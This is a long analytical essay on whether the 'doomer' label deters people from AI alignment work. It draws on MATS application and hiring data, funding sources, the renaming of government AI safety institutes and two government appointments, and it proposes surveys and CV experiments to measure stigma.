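Researchers' answers about risk don't show whether labels put any of them off alignment work, because they don't explain why someone chose a job. A vision researcher with a p(doom) of 10% might love vision research, need a lab's salary, or live in a city without any safety organisations. She might think alignment is hopeless, or that it is going well enough without her. She might also have been afraid of being known as the doomer in her department. Some worried people also choose to stay close to the technology. In July 2026,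 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for government help in developing ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

A survey that measured only fear would also not show which researchers are undecided about working on alignment, and theirs are the decisions a label would change most easily. Someone with a p(doom) of 40% may never have considered changing jobs, while someone with a p(doom) of 3% may have recently turned down an alignment job.

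A better survey would ask worried researchers directly why they don't work on safety. It would first ask whether they knew such jobs existed, whether they had ever considered one, and how close they came to taking it. Then it would let them give their reasons in their own words, as the UCL team did with worries, before showing them a list of possible reasons. If the list came first, some people might choose "I was afraid of being called a doomer" even if they had never thought of it before.

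People may not want to admit, even to themselves, that a joke influenced their career. Social scientists use a method called a list experiment for awkward questions like this. They randomly split respondents into two groups and show the first group four ordinary reasons for not working on safety, such as pay or location. The second group sees the same four reasons plus a fifth, that they did not want others to think of them as doomers. Everyone reports only how many reasons apply, so nobody has to reveal which ones. If the first group averages 1.9 reasons and the second 2.0, the difference of 0.1 suggests that the label influenced about 10% of respondents.

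Privacy makes the estimate less precise. A survey the size of the 2023 one would include about 1,100 people who gave extinction at least a 10% chance, or 550 in each group. If the number of reasons typically varied by about one from person to person, the margin of error would be roughly 12 percentage points, so an effect on one worried researcher in ten could easily be mistaken for chance. The organisers would need either several times as many worried respondents or people willing to answer the question openly.

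## Career choices and hiring

If the word "doomer" scares people away from alignment research, the field's training programmes should have fewer applicants than they otherwise would. The best-documented programme is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a twelve-week fellowship, mainly in Berkeley and London, that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers from frontier labs and non-profits. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years.

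### Applications to MATS

MATS's unsigned analysis of its admissions data, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, gives the number of completed applications for five cohorts.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Change from the same season a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | +23% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | +48% |
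| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | +52% |

These figures start too late to check Transformer's twentyfold increase. They show applications nearly doubling in two years, so most of the increase must have come earlier. A programme that reached 1,400 applications by growing twentyfold would have started with about 70.

MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants said they had applied before, which leaves about 1,640 new ones. Even if everyone who applied in summer 2024 was new, the number of new applicants has grown by almost 40% since then.

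White House advisers declared "doomer narratives" wrong in August 2025, and the next two cohorts had the fastest growth in the table. This is weak evidence against the view that the insult does a lot of damage. It may still have deterred some people, but if it deterred many, interest must otherwise have risen by even more to produce this growth.

MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026, and 108 applicants accepted, according to its *Stream–applicant matching*. Roughly one applicant in eighteen got an offer, so if the label deters someone who would have got a place, another applicant takes it. The earlier calculation with 3,000 imaginary people, by contrast, assumed that everyone who chose safety work got to do it, so each person the label put off meant one fewer researcher.

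Suppose the label had put off a fifth of the people who would otherwise have applied, strong and weak candidates alike. About 2,750 would have applied without it, and 24 of the best 120 would be missing from the actual pool. MATS would still have 120 fellows, but 24 would come from just below the cut-off. They might be almost as good. MATS put 63 more applicants on a waiting list (MATS 2026), and in earlier cohorts what people wrote in their applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated them. The loss would be worse if the label mainly put off people the field lacks, such as those who doubt its assumptions.

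It is too early to tell whether the publicity around Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic has affected career choices. Coxon announced his resignation on 9 September 2026, and *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the days that followed. The application deadline for the MATS winter 2027 cohort had passed three days before the announcement. Applications for the summer 2027 cohort open on 17 December, according to MATS, and that round will be the first to show whether the publicity attracted or deterred applicants.

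### A growing field in a faster-growing industry

Applications measure interest, but most applicants don't get in, and the number of people who work on AI safety is harder to establish. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that the field grew from the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022, 300 of them technical, to about 1,100 in 2025, 600 of them technical. In October 2026 Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, spoke of "two to three thousand people" working full time on making AI go well. That description is looser than "AI safety", so the field has not necessarily doubled in a year.

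The LessWrong post estimates that the number of technical safety staff grows by 21% a year. One reader replied that capabilities research seemed to be growing by 30% to 40% a year, noting that OpenAI had gone from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. If safety grows at 21% and capabilities at 35%, safety shrinks by about a tenth each year relative to capabilities, which would be consistent with labels deterring people from safety work.

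The apparent growth pattern could also result from a bad estimate. The post assumes that every organisation has had its present number of safety staff since it was founded. Google DeepMind's 30 or so therefore count from 2010, which makes the early field look too big and its growth too slow. If the estimates of 300 technical workers in 2022 and 600 in 2025 are right, growth was closer to 26% a year. The staff numbers come from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, followed by what the post calls an intuitive guess. The OpenAI figure has the opposite fault, since it includes lawyers and salespeople.

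Vacancies show a similar pattern. According to the Ukrainian news report *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026), LinkedIn's chief executive told a conference that job adverts related to AI safety had risen by 91% in twelve months. Adverts for AI forensic analysts rose by 169%, and those for specialists who install AI in customers' systems by 226%. But "AI safety" here includes jobs such as writing child protection policy, and the two faster-growing occupations are new, so there may have been almost no adverts for them to begin with.

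Hiring depends on employers as well as on willing workers, and in AI safety the shortage seems to be on the employers' side. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described plenty of talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. Organisations therefore hired only those who needed little supervision. De Santis, in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*, mentions a database of more than 16,000 candidates that the organisation searches for employers who want to make advanced AI go well. That is at least five candidates for every person in Erwan's estimate. Many of them may be unsuitable or only mildly interested, but with so many candidates it is difficult to argue that stigma is what limits the size of the field.

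MATS has 631 alumni, and 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. MATS's report on its spring extension followed up on 36 fellows from early 2024. Within five months, 61% were working full time on AI safety, but a third of the group were doing independent research and 17% had no job yet. The fellows without jobs had already accepted whatever stigma the field carries, so their obstacle was a shortage of employers rather than fear of that stigma. In a 2024 MATS survey of early alumni, three said they worked on AI capabilities, two of them in pretraining at Anthropic.

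### What entrants say

Fellows in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, who had already joined the field, said their biggest remaining obstacles to a career in AI safety were their publication record and funding. Reputation among friends or in the wider industry was not at the top. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, recalls being told in the first month that newcomers to the field have to find out "what tier of god-tier you are". Kidd, who had a physics doctorate, took the remark to mean that the degree was not enough. A student who hears things like that may stay away for fear of failing, regardless of what venture capitalists think of the field.

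Alumni answers are also evidence against stigma. In a 2025 survey, MATS asked former fellows how the programme had helped them. The most common answer was better research skills, from 32 people, but 30 said that it had strengthened their CV and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. A programme with "alignment" in its original name evidently looks good to the employers these people wanted to work for. It might look less good to an investor who posts "e/acc", but few of the alumni had reason to seek such an investor's opinion. The survey was voluntary, and satisfied alumni were presumably more likely to answer.

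Surveys of fellows cover only those who were admitted, so they will include few people whom the label put off, even if there are thousands of them outside the program. The returning applicants are a little more informative, since 569 people applied again after being rejected, but they too had decided at least once that they could tolerate the label.

Researchers studying UFOs, another awkward subject, avoided this problem by surveying people outside the field. For *Faculty perceptions of unidentified aerial phenomena* (2023), Marissa Yingling, Charlton Yingling and Bethany Bell surveyed 1,460 tenured and tenure-track academics in 14 disciplines at 144 American research universities. About 4% had done research on the subject, while more than a third had at least some interest in doing so. Around four in ten said they would be more likely to research it if a reputable scholar in their discipline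 did.

The last answer is the most useful one for alignment. A respected colleague's involvement does not improve the data on strange lights, so people who would follow that colleague are probably thinking about their own standing, although some may just trust the colleague's judgement about what is worth studying. Alignment research has had reputable scholars such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for several years. If academics in the two fields are similar, some of those who once stayed out to protect their reputations should have joined by now. Naomi Saphra's account of a "super hot topic" in computer science departments is consistent with this.

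The gap between interest and participation applies less well to alignment. Academics who are curious about UFOs have little funding to apply for and no obvious employer, so many wouldn't study them even if nobody laughed, whereas alignment has paid jobs. Also, only a small minority of those invited answered the survey, and academics who find UFOs interesting were surely more likely to reply. Still, a similar survey of machine learning researchers would be easy to run, and it would show separately whether they would like to work on alignment and whether they worry about what colleagues would say, which surveys of p(doom) don't distinguish.

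### Who applies

A label could also affect what kind of people apply. Women are a minority of MATS applicants, but their share is growing. The shares below are calculated from the counts in MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* and cover only applicants who gave their gender, about 60% of the total in the latest cohort. "Passed" means that mentors judged the applicant good enough.

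| Cohort | Women among applicants | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| Summer 2025 | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| Summer 2026 | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Over the four cohorts together, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women passed, so the gender imbalance comes almost entirely from who applies. Many applicants come from computer science, which is mostly male, and this may explain much of the imbalance. The label "doomer" could also deter women if they expect to suffer more than men for joining an unpopular group, but that explanation would have to account for why the share of women at MATS rose during the years when the insult was common.

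Applicants' education is a better place to look for an academic stigma, because people with doctorates have spent years building a reputation among professors. Between summer 2024 and winter 2025–26, the share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28%, or from about 240 people to about 360. The figure for summer 2026 is 8%, but the categories for that cohort add up to 75%, so the programme probably changed how it asked or recorded the question. The analysis concludes that applicants are becoming less credentialed and that the share with only a bachelor's degree has grown, but its own table shows that share falling from 44% to 35%.

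The theory's most specific prediction is about politics. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Jasmine Sun says that Marc Andreessen, David Sacks and others on the tech right have tied AI safety to "woke" attempts to regulate speech and labour. If that worked, the label should put off conservative engineers far more than liberal ones, and conservatives' share of applicants should have fallen since 2023 relative to their share of computer science students. MATS reports its applicants' gender and race but not their party, so its figures can't test this. A shortage of conservatives would also be weak evidence by itself, since the field recruits heavily from universities and the San Francisco Bay Area.

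### What selectors look for

Employers that hire alignment researchers seem to treat a reputation for worrying about AI as a qualification, though some other employers might see it as a sign of poor judgement.

The best figures come from MATS, which required applicants for summer 2026 to rank several risks from AI and scored each ranking from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched a reference order. The stated aim was to find out whether people were working on AI safety "for the right reasons". MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* splits the applicants into five groups by score and reports how many in each group were shortlisted by at least one mentor.

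| Agreement with the reference order | Average score | Shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

Applicants who agreed most with the programme about which dangers matter were four times as likely to interest a mentor as those who agreed least. Much of this gap probably reflects knowledge of the field rather than favouritism, because someone who has read a lot about alignment will both know the expected ranking of dangers and write a better application. The link is also fairly weak. In a random pair of one shortlisted and one rejected applicant, the shortlisted one has the higher agreement score about 65% of the time. Among those who reached the last stage of the main technical track, the figure drops to 61%.

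Even so, the programme's analysts call the question an easy and effective screen and recommend keeping it, citing an internal memo that recommends stricter filtering on commitment to AI safety. Such screening favours applicants who hold strong beliefs about AI safety, whereas people who fear stigma expect those beliefs to count against them. This could compound the label's effect. If "doomer" mostly puts off the undecided, and the admissions process then prefers the convinced, newcomers will resemble the stereotype more closely than if only one of these filters applied.

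Simply being part of the AI safety scene counted for much less. The number of kinds of AI safety activity that applicants listed, such as courses and research programmes, barely predicted who would be shortlisted. It scored 52.5%, where chance would give 50%.

Applicants with connections in AI safety did better. In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation made a shortlist, compared with 7.2% of those without one. Applicants with a referee from academic machine learning had a smaller advantage (11.3% against 7.1%), and those with a referee from an industry outside AI were shortlisted less often than those without one (4.4% against 9.2%). A referee at a safety organisation usually means that the applicant has already done some work there, so the advantage may partly reflect experience. About 140 of the 189 people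 shortlisted had no referee from a safety organisation.

Permanent jobs may be harder for outsiders to get. The hiring managers in MATS's interviews relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong recommendation from a colleague they trusted. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references; one complaint was that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Transformer describes a Bay Area field in which nearly every researcher has close friends, colleagues or lovers at neighbouring organisations and labs, so anyone already inside can easily find trusted colleagues. A programmer who avoided that network to escape the word "doomer" may lose a job years later to someone with better references, even if the hiring manager has never used the word.

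### Do frontier labs want worried people?

Sun thinks frontier labs have courted researchers who care about safety. For their first few years, the labs mostly talked to investors and to the few people able to build the technology. Many of those researchers cared about safety, so an executive who did not "might pretend to". Sun's examples are Google's promises about an ethics board and military uses when it bought DeepMind, and much of what Sam Altman has said about risk.

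Outsiders can't know whether any particular executive was pretending to be worried, and Sun presents the point about Altman as arguable. But the claim about recruitment holds even if every executive was sincere. Sounding worried can attract researchers only if good researchers are worried themselves, and a company that advertises its concern can hardly hold the same concern against an applicant. On this account, "doomer" was close to a compliment in the labour market that matters most for alignment.

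Most of the documented evidence comes from Anthropic. In autumn 2026 it advertised temporary research posts for professors, company founders and senior engineers who wanted to move into AI safety, at rates equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Applicants needed no background in machine learning. The possible mentors included Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic and used to work at MIRI. Carlsmith spent almost seven years at a large funder of AI safety work, leading a team whose hypotheses somebody summed up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", then left to help design the character of Anthropic's models (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025).

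These cases show that a public record of worrying about AI does not bar someone from a well-paid job at a frontier lab. They don't show that it helps, since both men had expertise that Anthropic wanted. Anthropic is also the lab where such a record should do the least harm, and neither man joined a team whose main job was making models more powerful. The closest evidence about such teams comes from the two MATS alumni in pretraining, who were also at Anthropic.

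MATS reports that frontier lab teams that put safety methods into products hire mostly from the company's own engineers. Outsiders have a better chance in safety research, where "strong mission alignment" can count in their favour. These findings summarise impressions from 23 conversations, only some of them with people at labs. "Mission alignment" here means sincere commitment to the work, which a hiring manager could value while still avoiding a candidate who posts daily that the company should shut down.

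Employers who avoid doomers are most likely to be start-ups and venture capitalists, the groups in which Sun finds most of the contempt for doomers. Few of them hire alignment researchers, but they do hire engineers who might later become alignment researchers. A young engineer who wants to keep both options open therefore has a reason to be careful about which reading groups to list on a CV.

### An experiment

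An experiment could settle whether that caution is justified, with a method that economists already use to study discrimination. They send employers made-up CVs that are identical except for one detail, such as a name that suggests the applicant's race, and count the replies.

Employers' reactions to the word "doomer" are difficult to separate from their reactions to the opinion it describes. A study could try to separate them with three versions of a CV, each listing the same degree, the same skills and the same two years of organising a student reading group. The first would describe the group as a reading group on machine learning, the second as a reading group on catastrophic risks from AI, and the third as "Doomers' Club, a reading group on catastrophic risks from AI". A difference in responses to the first and second would show how employers react to the interest itself. A difference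 between the second and third would nearly isolate the effect of the label, though some employers might simply dislike the joke.

If one CV in ten normally gets a reply, sending employers about 430 copies of each version, with and without the label, would give an 80% chance of detecting a label that halves the reply rate. Detecting a fall from 10% to 8% would take about 3,200 of each. The safety field is far too small for this, with only 67 active technical organisations in the 2025 count, and its hiring managers would soon notice many CVs listing the same "doomer" club, so the study would have to use ordinary technology companies. Within the field, MATS could study real applications instead. It already hides some details from reviewers, so it could replace words like "doomer" or "e/acc" with neutral descriptions in a random half of the applications and compare how reviewers rank the two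 groups.

A recruiter could test the applicants' side by sending computer science students job adverts that differ only in the label. One version would quote a newspaper calling the organisation "a leading AI safety group", and the other would quote one calling it "a leading group of AI doomers". Every student on a given campus should get the same version, because friends will compare them. Suppose a fifth of students would normally click through to the application form. Detecting an 11% drop in clicks, the size of the shortfall in the imaginary example, would then take about 5,000 students for each version, and more after accounting for similarities between students on the same campus. The recruiter should also count finished applications, since many students who click may not go on to a career in the field. Asking students a few questions about p(doom) some weeks beforehand would show whether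 those put off by the label are the undecided ones.

The two halves would be more useful together. If students shunned the "doomers" while employers treated all three CVs alike, the students would be giving something up to avoid a penalty that employers do not impose, and careers advisers could tell them so.

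## Funding and government posts

Fellows at MATS named money among the biggest obstacles to a career in AI safety and ranked reputation lower. But reputation could still affect them through funders and governments. A billionaire who doesn't want newspapers to say he backs doomers can fund malaria nets instead, and a minister can appoint a less controversial scientist.

### Who pays for alignment research

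Frontier labs probably spend more on alignment research than anyone else, though they rarely publish how much. At the rates Anthropic advertised for its temporary research posts, a team of 100 would cost $35 million to $50 million, excluding computing power.

Outside the labs, the largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Transformer puts Coefficient's grants for all work on advanced AI, including policy, at more than $205 million since January 2024, which is probably an undercount because some grants are not public.

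Single grants can now be very large. Timaeus, which studies how neural networks change as they learn, started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four people who chose grants for the charity Manifund, including Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd. Timaeus later merged with another group, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund describes this as Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever.

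*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences as funders alongside Coefficient. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer. Schmidt Sciences, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt co-founded, is not an EA organisation, so an established alignment group can evidently raise money outside the movement.

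Governments provide less funding. Transformer reports that US federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research, which is one reason researchers turn to EA donors. Britain is the main exception. Its AI Security Institute does its own research and has put more than £15 million into grants.

### A few sympathetic donors

Donors who share alignment researchers' worries protect their funding from other people's contempt. Suppose a nonprofit has a $10 million budget, and 80% of it comes from a donor who doesn't care about the word "doomer". The donors who give the other 20% do care, and they halve their donations because of the label. The nonprofit loses $1 million, or 10% of its budget. If the proportions were reversed, it would lose 40%.

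This protection depends on the main donor continuing to give. When Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022, his Future Fund collapsed too, and some AI safety groups never got money they had planned to spend. Donors also have their own reputations to consider. In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, stopped supporting several causes, including the organisation that runs LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who leads that organisation, attributed the decision largely to concern about reputation. If he is right, part of the field lost money because of an unpopular association, although he lost the grant himself and can't know everything the donors considered.

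Other cases are harder to interpret. When the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that wanted strict regulation, was running out of money in 2025, one sympathiser wondered whether hostile press coverage had worried its funders. The same person pointed out that many big funders own shares in AI companies, which would give them a different reason to avoid the group.

Relying on a few donors also makes it easier to label everyone they support. The same donors pay for courses, technical research and political campaigns, so a critic can link an interpretability researcher to a campaign against superintelligence through their shared funding, even if the researcher has never met the campaigners and disagrees with them.

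### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

*You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Eva Roytburg, 2025), a Fortune article, describes a November 2025 post in which David Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires and the groups they fund. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and estimates that these donors have given more than $1 billion. That is a lot for a young field, but it equals only about ten of the $100 million pay packages at AI labs.

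As evidence that the money had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many other ways that could explain the gap. If donors had frightened Americans with talk of extinction, extinction should also rank high among Americans' worries. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks it last, below job losses and damage to relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Seismic has an interest in showing that the public needs more persuading, but Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, also told Fortune that people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which he said aren't the billionaires' fears.

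The critics have a better argument when they ask for disclosure. A newspaper reader would want to know if one donor helped fund the reporter, the quoted expert and the think tank that supplied the statistics. Moskovitz and Tallinn also invested early in Anthropic, which could benefit from rules that are harder for its competitors to meet. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* found that the Tarbell Center was paying reporters at Bloomberg, *Time* and the *Guardian* with money from Open Philanthropy and other donors close to EA. Jasmine Sun had heard Tarbell fellows called shills. Politico had raised similar questions in 2023 about Horizon, a programme that places AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies, after Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for its first group.

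Tarbell says that donors have no control over what its fellows write. Open Philanthropy told Fortune that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also wants AI's benefits. Adelstein added that the risk is no less serious because some rich people believe in it. He is right, but readers may still want to know who paid, and "funded by Coefficient Giving" is more informative than the insult "doomer". Transformer discloses this kind of information about itself. The same standard would apply to Sacks, whose firm invests in technology companies.

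### Super PACs and subpoenas

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that in 2026 super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, called the AI safety community "doomers" and accused it of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Trump backed these super PACs. The best known, Leading the Future, had more than $100 million. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action. Sacks left his White House post early in the year for the President's science council, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), and later launched his own super PAC.

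These groups could affect interpretability research indirectly, by making politicians see it as the other side's cause, though none of them can cancel a grant for it. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that the money had polarised the field, and that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it.

OpenAI also used a lawsuit to ask its critics about their funding. Elon Musk had sued to stop the company's restructuring, and in October 2025 several small nonprofits revealed that OpenAI had subpoenaed them in the case. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, said a sheriff's deputy had delivered a demand for his private messages. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, received a similar demand. Both groups denied that Musk funded them, and Calvin accused OpenAI of intimidation. Jason Kwon,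 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that the company was entitled to ask who was backing its opponents.

Even an organisation with nothing to hide has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena, and a donor who values privacy might give elsewhere. But OpenAI said its concern was Musk, not anyone's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe, and the nonprofits it subpoenaed mostly do advocacy. An alignment researcher at a university would have had little reason to expect a subpoena.

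### Institutes that dropped the word "safety"

Governments have been removing "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, possibly because officials find the word embarrassing. The effect on researchers depends on whether the institutes' work and funding also changed.

Britain acted first. In February 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Within days Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The timing suggests that Britain wanted to please Washington. The reason given in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* is that the new name better fits the institute's focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", but the same announcement introduced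 a team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Alignment remained part of the institute's work. Ten days later the government told Parliament, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. In July the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers. Researchers who study bias had more reason to complain, though few people call them doomers. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the technology industry, objected instead to the government institute's turn towards defence and national security.

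The budget did not collapse either. DSIT (2025), the department responsible, planned £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, enough to keep current operations going. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, equal to half of the £240 million planned for those four years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the increase to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models.

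The US government began dropping the term "AI safety" before it renamed the US AI Safety Institute, which is housed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent partner scientists a new agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" and instead asked them to reduce ideological bias in AI models. The institute was already a target for staff cuts. According to Axios (2025), the government was dismissing recent recruits across all its departments, and most of the institute's staff were recent recruits because the institute was new. The cuts would therefore have threatened it whatever it was called.

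Officials do not seem to have decided to avoid the word "safety" at that point. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan to keep the word in the institute's name and leave its duties largely the same. A few days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) complains of "censorship and regulations" but still assigns the centre to test AI for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of its "core mission under a new name". His organisation lobbies for AI safeguards, so it had a reason to emphasise what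 had been kept.

In May 2026, NIST removed "Safety" from the name of its partner consortium and, according to The National (2026), said the consortium would now focus on innovation and adoption. But it also restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security.

That autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change had nothing to do with doomers. Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" because "It's not artificial, it's super". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies have not managed to do so. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The administration,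 which had earlier dropped "safety" from the centre's name, was now using a word that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous with a 2014 book about AI destroying humanity.

CAISSI has serious problems. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that it has no permanent director, has stopped publishing its research, and must report informally to the White House, according to two anonymous former officials. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding. But Congress also provided up to $10 million in 2024, when the name still contained "Safety", and the centre stopped publishing more than a year after it dropped the word. It still issues guidance, including a NIST draft on measuring how much AI increases what people can do.

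The new name may even have protected the work, which would mean officials avoided the word "safety" so that they could keep working on it. A Republican senator can more easily defend a centre for "standards and innovation" than one for "safety", and Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, has called for more of the centre's research in a letter to senior officials (Budd, 2026). The public record doesn't show whether he would have written the same letter about a safety institute.

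### Two appointments

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings, and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over plans to give Christiano a senior post at the US AI Safety Institute, because they thought his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The staff were anonymous, and their number is unclear. The Commerce Department appointed him head of AI safety that April. Ars Technica called him an "AI doomer" in its headline about the appointment.

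The article cited Christiano's estimate of a 50% chance of "doom". In a 2023 LessWrong post, he had given more precise estimates of a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 22% chance of an AI takeover. Both estimates would make him "AGI-alarmed" in Bensinger's terms.

The objection to Christiano's ties was more substantial than the headline. Transformer reports that Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, and that the evaluator METR began as a project of his nonprofit. A government can manage such ties through disclosure and recusal, but these would not address an objection to his beliefs.

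Christiano kept working at the centre after Trump took office. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. The foundation says he remains a senior technical adviser at the US centre but will recuse himself from everything there that concerns OpenAI and from all model evaluations. In its announcement, the foundation praises him for taking the possibility of catastrophe seriously, the same belief that had earned him the label.

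Collin Burns had done alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic before the Commerce Department chose him to direct CAISI in April 2026. The department replaced him within days. According to a Washington Post report summarised by MeriTalk, the White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic. The department did not give this as a reason. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes an official who thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

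If the Post is right, Burns lost the job over past work at Anthropic. Axios describes officials later reopening "lines of communication" with the company, so the two had been on bad terms. Anyone who thinks of Anthropic as the doomers' company might assume that a former employee is a doomer. But two appointments with opposite results prove little. Christiano was among the best-known alignment researchers, so officials may have tolerated a reputation that would have ruled out someone less prominent. News reports also leave out people whom officials never considered.

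### Testing a change of wording

The words used to describe research can affect its public funding. The Washington Post reported that, in early 2025, National Science Foundation staff searched existing grants for words such as "bias" and "women" to find projects that might conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programmes. The search threatened AI ethics researchers more than alignment researchers.

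Comparing grants before and after a funder changes its wording would show whether "AI safety" has a similar effect. The British institute is a poor case, because it changed its priorities along with its name and had made few grants before. A better case would be a funder that renamed a programme but kept the same reviewers, criteria and budget. Researchers could compare the proposals it accepted with those accepted by a similar programme that kept its name. They would have to read the proposals in full, since applicants would also change their wording to suit the new title.

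An experiment would be quicker. A funder could take real proposals and prepare two summaries of each, identical except that one uses "AI safety" where the other uses "AI reliability". Two reviewers, randomly assigned one version each, would score each proposal out of ten. If their scores for the same proposal typically differed by about two points, 125 proposals would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point penalty for the word "safety". Repeating this with a press cutting that called the applicants "doomers" would test the label itself. Political appointees should take part as well as scientists, because the people who renamed the institutes were not reviewing research proposals.

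## Speaking up inside AI companies

Even an alignment researcher with a job and a budget may hold back what they think. Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab believes that a new model is dangerous but says nothing in a meeting. She may worry that colleagues will see her as a doomer, that she will lose her job, or that she will lose shares if she leaves too early. She may have signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Or she may judge it best to stay quiet because she likes her employer, thinks its rivals are worse, and isn't sure she is right.

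Only the first reason involves a label, and nobody else in the meeting can tell which one applies. The reasons also overlap. A manager who considers an employee a doomer may pass them over for promotion, so an employee can worry about their reputation because it affects their salary.

### What people believe and what they say

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly misrepresenting what one believes because of social pressure. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) applies the idea to Eastern Europe, where communist governments that had looked secure collapsed within months in 1989. Kuran argued that many people had long disliked these governments but pretended otherwise, so everyone overestimated their support. Once a few people protested openly, others stopped pretending, and the speed of the change surprised even those who took part.

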